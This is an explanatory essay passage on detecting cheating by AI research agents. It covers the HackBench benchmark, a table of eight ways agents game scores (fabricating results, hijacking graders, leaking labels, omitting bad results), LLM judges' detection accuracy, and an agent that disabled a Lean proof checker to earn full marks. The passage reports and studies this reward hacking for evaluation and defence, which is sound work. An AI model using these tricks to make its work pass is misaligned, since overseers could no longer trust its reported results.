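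Anthropic responds by choosing its problems carefully. In its August study of ten alignment failures, it cites Bowkis and colleagues to argue that such problems are comparatively safe to automate, partly because benchmarks can measure progress on them. Starting with these problems is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection for problems without good benchmarks. Another reader asked Bowkis and colleagues why their model of research leaves out serendipity and theories of how science works. These omissions might make the model less realistic, but they don't show that people can judge fuzzy work reliably.

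The disagreement is partly about how often experts miss important errors, which researchers could measure by planting faults. They could insert known mistakes into safety assessments, such as two tests that share a hidden weakness, and ask experts to review these alongside sound assessments. If the experts found nearly all the mistakes, Carlsmith's optimism would look better justified. A low detection rate would support Bowkis and colleagues, particularly if the experts were confident in the flawed assessments they approved.

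## Searching run logs and benchmarks for faults

Planted faults can also show how well a language model finds cheating in a run log. PostTrainBench and Anthropic's August study both used LLM judges to find cheating, so their published cheating rates depend on how accurate the judges are. In tests so far, judges have missed many cases and have sometimes flagged agents that had not cheated. Models can also search a benchmark for faults, such as leaked answers, that make its scores misleading.

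### HackBench

In October 2026, Meta researchers released HackBench, a set of 169 run logs for testing whether a model can find the exact commands an agent used to game its score. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the logs from 13 machine-learning research tasks, such as training a language model on a fixed computing budget. One task is based on Anthropic's April study of weak teachers. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2 and worked only through terminal commands.

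In early trials, agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and those that did used only a few methods. Li and colleagues therefore created 128 of the cases by planting cheating in real logs. GLM-5.2 inserted the cheating commands and then edited any later output they would have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked that each insertion was cheating and that the log still made sense, and people settled the disagreements. In the other 41 cases, the agents themselves had cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the candidates for these, and people checked them.

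HackBench sorts the cheating into eight categories. The examples below apply them to the leaf classifier.

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Invents or duplicates results | Writes a results file without running the test |
| Grader hijack | Alters the scoring program | Makes the script skip blurred photographs |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out answers in training, selection or prediction | Trains on the 200 test labels |
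| Omission | Leaves out unfavourable results | Averages only the best seeds |
| Synthetic substitution | Replaces the required data, model or test with an easier one | Tests on pictures it generated itself |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled | Presents an old classifier's saved answers as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known properties of the test set | Calls exactly half the leaves diseased because the test is balanced |
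| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the score measures | Answers "healthy" without opening the photograph when only speed counts |

Some of these faults are hard to recognise without knowing the task. In one task, the agent has to find a better way to train simulated robots to move. A robot that stands still collects about 1,000 points per episode just for not falling over. The commands that train such a robot look like ordinary training commands, so a judge has to know that the robot was supposed to travel to recognise the fault.

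Cheating is also a very small part of most logs. The median log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is cheating. A few logs contain far more, with up to 383 cheating commands.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged commands that are really cheating. Recall is the share of cheating commands that the judge flags. Suppose a log contains four cheating commands, and a judge flags five commands, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

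F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A judge that flagged every command in a typical HackBench log would have perfect recall, but its F1 would be below 0.01.

Li and colleagues calculated the three measures for each log and averaged them over all 169. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100, rounded to one decimal place.

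| Judge | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.0 | 44.7 | 38.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 33.0 |

Claude Opus 5 did best. A judge's score falls both when it misses cheating and when it flags innocent commands, so Claude Opus 5's score doesn't mean that it overlooked 35% of the cheating runs. In a log with one cheating command, a judge that flags that command and one innocent one gets an F1 of 67, though its flags would satisfy an evaluator who only wants to know which runs to examine. The scores therefore probably understate how useful these judges are for raising an alarm.

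Finding a cheating command also seems much harder than recognising one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had helped to check the planted cases, yet each scored only a little over 50 at finding them in the full logs. GLM-5.2, which planted them, came last. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest recall, but that figure may be too high, because any natural cheating it overlooked while picking candidates never entered the benchmark.

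HackBench has two larger limitations. First, every log contains cheating, so the benchmark can't measure how often a judge would accuse an honest agent. Its precision score reflects false accusations only in runs where the agent did cheat. Second, a model planted about three-quarters of the cases, and a judge may perform differently on planted cheating than on natural cheating. A planted command may be easier to notice because it doesn't fit the agent's plan, or harder because the agent never discussed it.

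### When most runs are honest

False alarms matter a great deal when cheating is rare. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. As an illustration, suppose that exactly 39 of those runs involved cheating, and that a checker catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. These two rates are invented. The checker would flag

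- 39 × 0.90 ≈ 35 cheating runs
- 1,562 × 0.05 ≈ 78 honest runs.

The checker would raise about 113 alarms, of which only about 35, or 31%, would be correct. It would also miss four cheating runs. If half of the runs involved cheating, about 95% of the same checker's alarms would be correct.

Real judges can do considerably worse. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts on ordinary logs from several benchmarks with those of human graders. One search was for runs in which the agent had access to the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases the graders identified and wrongly flagged 16% of the other runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%.

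The illustration would produce about 277 alarms at GPT-5.4's rates, 27 of them correct, and about 94 at Sonnet's, 16 of them correct. The comparison is rough because Mohl and colleagues were looking for faults in benchmarks, which need not involve cheating by the agent. They also didn't try to get the best performance from the models. Using both models didn't remove the trade-off. Counting a flag from either one caught 75% of the cases but increased false flags to 20% of the other runs. Averaging their severity ratings and rounding down cut false flags to 4% but caught only 39% of the cases.

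A second reading can remove many false alarms. Chen and colleagues used one judge to scan every log and then Claude Opus 4.8 to review each flagged log in full. In the illustration, if a second reviewer confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 32 correct and 8 false alarms would remain. A reviewer that tended to make the same mistakes as the first judge would remove fewer false alarms. Rereading only the flagged logs also cannot catch the four cheating runs that the first judge missed.

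*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives a more encouraging result, with only 3.5% of its honest coding logs flagged by every model tested. This figure leaves out honest logs that only some of the models flagged, so any one model may have raised many more false alarms. The models also tended to treat a run as harmless if the user in the log had gone along with what the agent did.

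### Evidence from outside the log

A judge may also lack the information it needs. An agent's log usually doesn't record which files the host computer passed to the grader or where the final score came from. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records such events outside the agent's control. The system was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had cheated, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the log.

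A judge that notices a loophole in a task still has to establish whether the agent used it, because an honest agent can work on the same task. In one task, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. One agent did this from the files supplied, another downloaded the hidden answers from the task's public repository, and both got the same score.

Even an attempt to cheat may not affect the score. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It tried to edit stored build files and gave up. It then submitted code that switched off part of the proof checker, and received full marks for an invalid proof. A judge that flagged only the attempted edits would be right that the agent cheated but would miss how it got the score.

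*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) detects cheating without anyone having to read the log. It puts a tempting shortcut in a separate folder and automatically records whether the agent opens it, so every flagged run is one where the agent did open it. But an agent that cheats in another way is counted as honest, so the measured rate of cheating is only a lower bound.

Evaluators also have to keep enough material for someone else to check the verdict later. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends keeping the task's rules, the full log, the submitted files and a record of the scoring. The rules are essential because the same action can be acceptable in one task and cheating in another. For example, an agent repairing software is expected to read the files around the bug, but reading a stored copy of the official repair is cheating. As with papers, an auditor who sees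 only the finished result will miss much of this behaviour.

### Faults in existing benchmarks

Sometimes the log shows that the benchmark is at fault. Mohl and colleagues found several cases in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results. One task told the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The labels were written in the plotting program, so GPT-5.4 read them there and never ran the programs. CORE-Bench could also be too strict, such as when it marked "light blue" wrong because the expected answer was "blue".

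The judges also misinterpreted some benchmarks. They flagged nearly every run of a cybersecurity benchmark for accessing hidden information, although finding it was part of the task. So a person still has to check the flags, preferably someone who knows how the benchmark works.

Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many logs an evaluator should read before concluding that a fault is uncommon. Suppose a fault affects 5% of runs and a human reader notices it 80% of the time. The chance of finding nothing in n logs is

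(1 − 0.05 × 0.80)^n,

which falls below 5% at about 74 logs. If a model notices the fault only half the time, it needs about 119. These figures agree with the study's recommendations of roughly 75 logs for people and 120 for models. Measuring how reliable the model is takes much more work. A useful estimate needs about 100 confirmed faults, so if one run in ten has a fault, people would have to read about 1,000 logs.

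Models can find other faults before any agent attempts the task. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and computing environment, and asked them to look for contradictions. Nine subject experts had reviewed ScienceAgentBench before its release, but the search found 12 faults in it, all of which its authors later confirmed. In one task, the instructions specified a list of chemical structures while the scoring program checked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

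Five models together found 83.3% of the 24 problems that experts had already identified when re-examining 50 bioinformatics tasks, for less than $15. This is good value as a first check, but the study didn't establish how many of the models' other findings were real faults, so having experts sort through them could cost much more than $15.

### Benchmarks built by agents

Such checks matter more when agents build the benchmarks themselves. Li and colleagues tested this with AutoBenchmark, in which an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 creates ten tasks for research agents and revises them over ten rounds. After each round, Muse Spark 1.1 and a weaker model attempt the tasks. The builder receives their logs and scores, and the verdicts of LLM judges that review the benchmark. It continues from a new version only if that version passes the review and is harder than the previous best.

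Without human direction, the agent built a benchmark that was far too easy. Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build it, scored 98.0 out of 100. The agent did better when people told it what to build.

| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench: does an author's reply answer a reviewer's criticism? | One sentence | 83.1 |
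| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed plan and selected sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench: has earlier research already refuted an idea? | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed plan and selected sources | 84.4 |

The drop from 98.0 to 65.9 can't all be due to human direction, because the two benchmarks cover different subjects. The comparison within Rebuttal Bench is fairer, and there the detailed plan lowered the score by 17.2 points, compared with only 6.3 points on Graveyard Bench. Each benchmark has just ten tasks, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

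People could also help once the work had stalled. In a third benchmark, about training programs with hidden bugs, the builder still scored above 92 on the tasks after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the work both with and without advice from people. The advice was to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete programs instead of excerpts, and test whether the repaired program behaved correctly. The best benchmark from the version with advice had a score of 64.2, compared with 88.1 for the version without it.

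A low score does not show that a benchmark is good, because agents also score badly when a task is broken, the grader is wrong or the instructions cannot be followed. A builder rewarded only for low scores could make every task impossible, so AutoBenchmark requires the builder's own reference solution to earn at least 90% of the marks before other models attempt the tasks. The LLM judges then check whether the benchmark measures the intended skill, is free of errors and leaks, could be solved by a stronger agent, and would be useful to researchers. A final judge assesses the benchmark as a whole.

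These reviews found faults that the scores could not reveal:

- **Leaked answers.** Notes in the supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the verdicts the agent was meant to reach. This pushed scores to the top of the scale, just as an easy task would.
- **Memorised bugs.** Two tasks used programming mistakes so well known that models had probably learned the repairs in training. A high score would then say little about their ability to find an unfamiliar bug.
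- **A missing source.** The builder cited a textbook chapter on causal inference, but the stored file was only the home page of a public health school. No score, high or low, could have exposed this.

The review also led the builder to abandon the version of Rebuttal Bench with the lowest score so far. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.4 on this fifth version, but the judges doubted that even a stronger agent could solve it. The builder went back to the third version and revised it again. Muse Spark scored 43.5 on the eighth version, which passed every check. Another company's model, which had not influenced the revisions, scored 39.1 on the eighth version, compared with 81 on the version built from a one-sentence brief, so the builder had not merely found weaknesses peculiar to Muse Spark.

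But the same model, Muse Spark 1.1, built the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and reviewed the benchmark, so it may have missed the same faults in all four roles. One of the published Graveyard Bench tasks looks like an example. According to the benchmark's description, the agent must propose ten ideas of its own and is never told which idea failed. In the published task, the agent is instead given the idea, lockable pesticide boxes for farming households, and must decide whether a large trial has refuted it. The correct answer is "refuted", which the instructions give away by requesting the details under the heading "Refuted Tuple Extraction" and by warning that a plausible mechanism does not outweigh a large trial that found no effect. If this version passed the review, the judges missed a leak much like the ones they had caught elsewhere.
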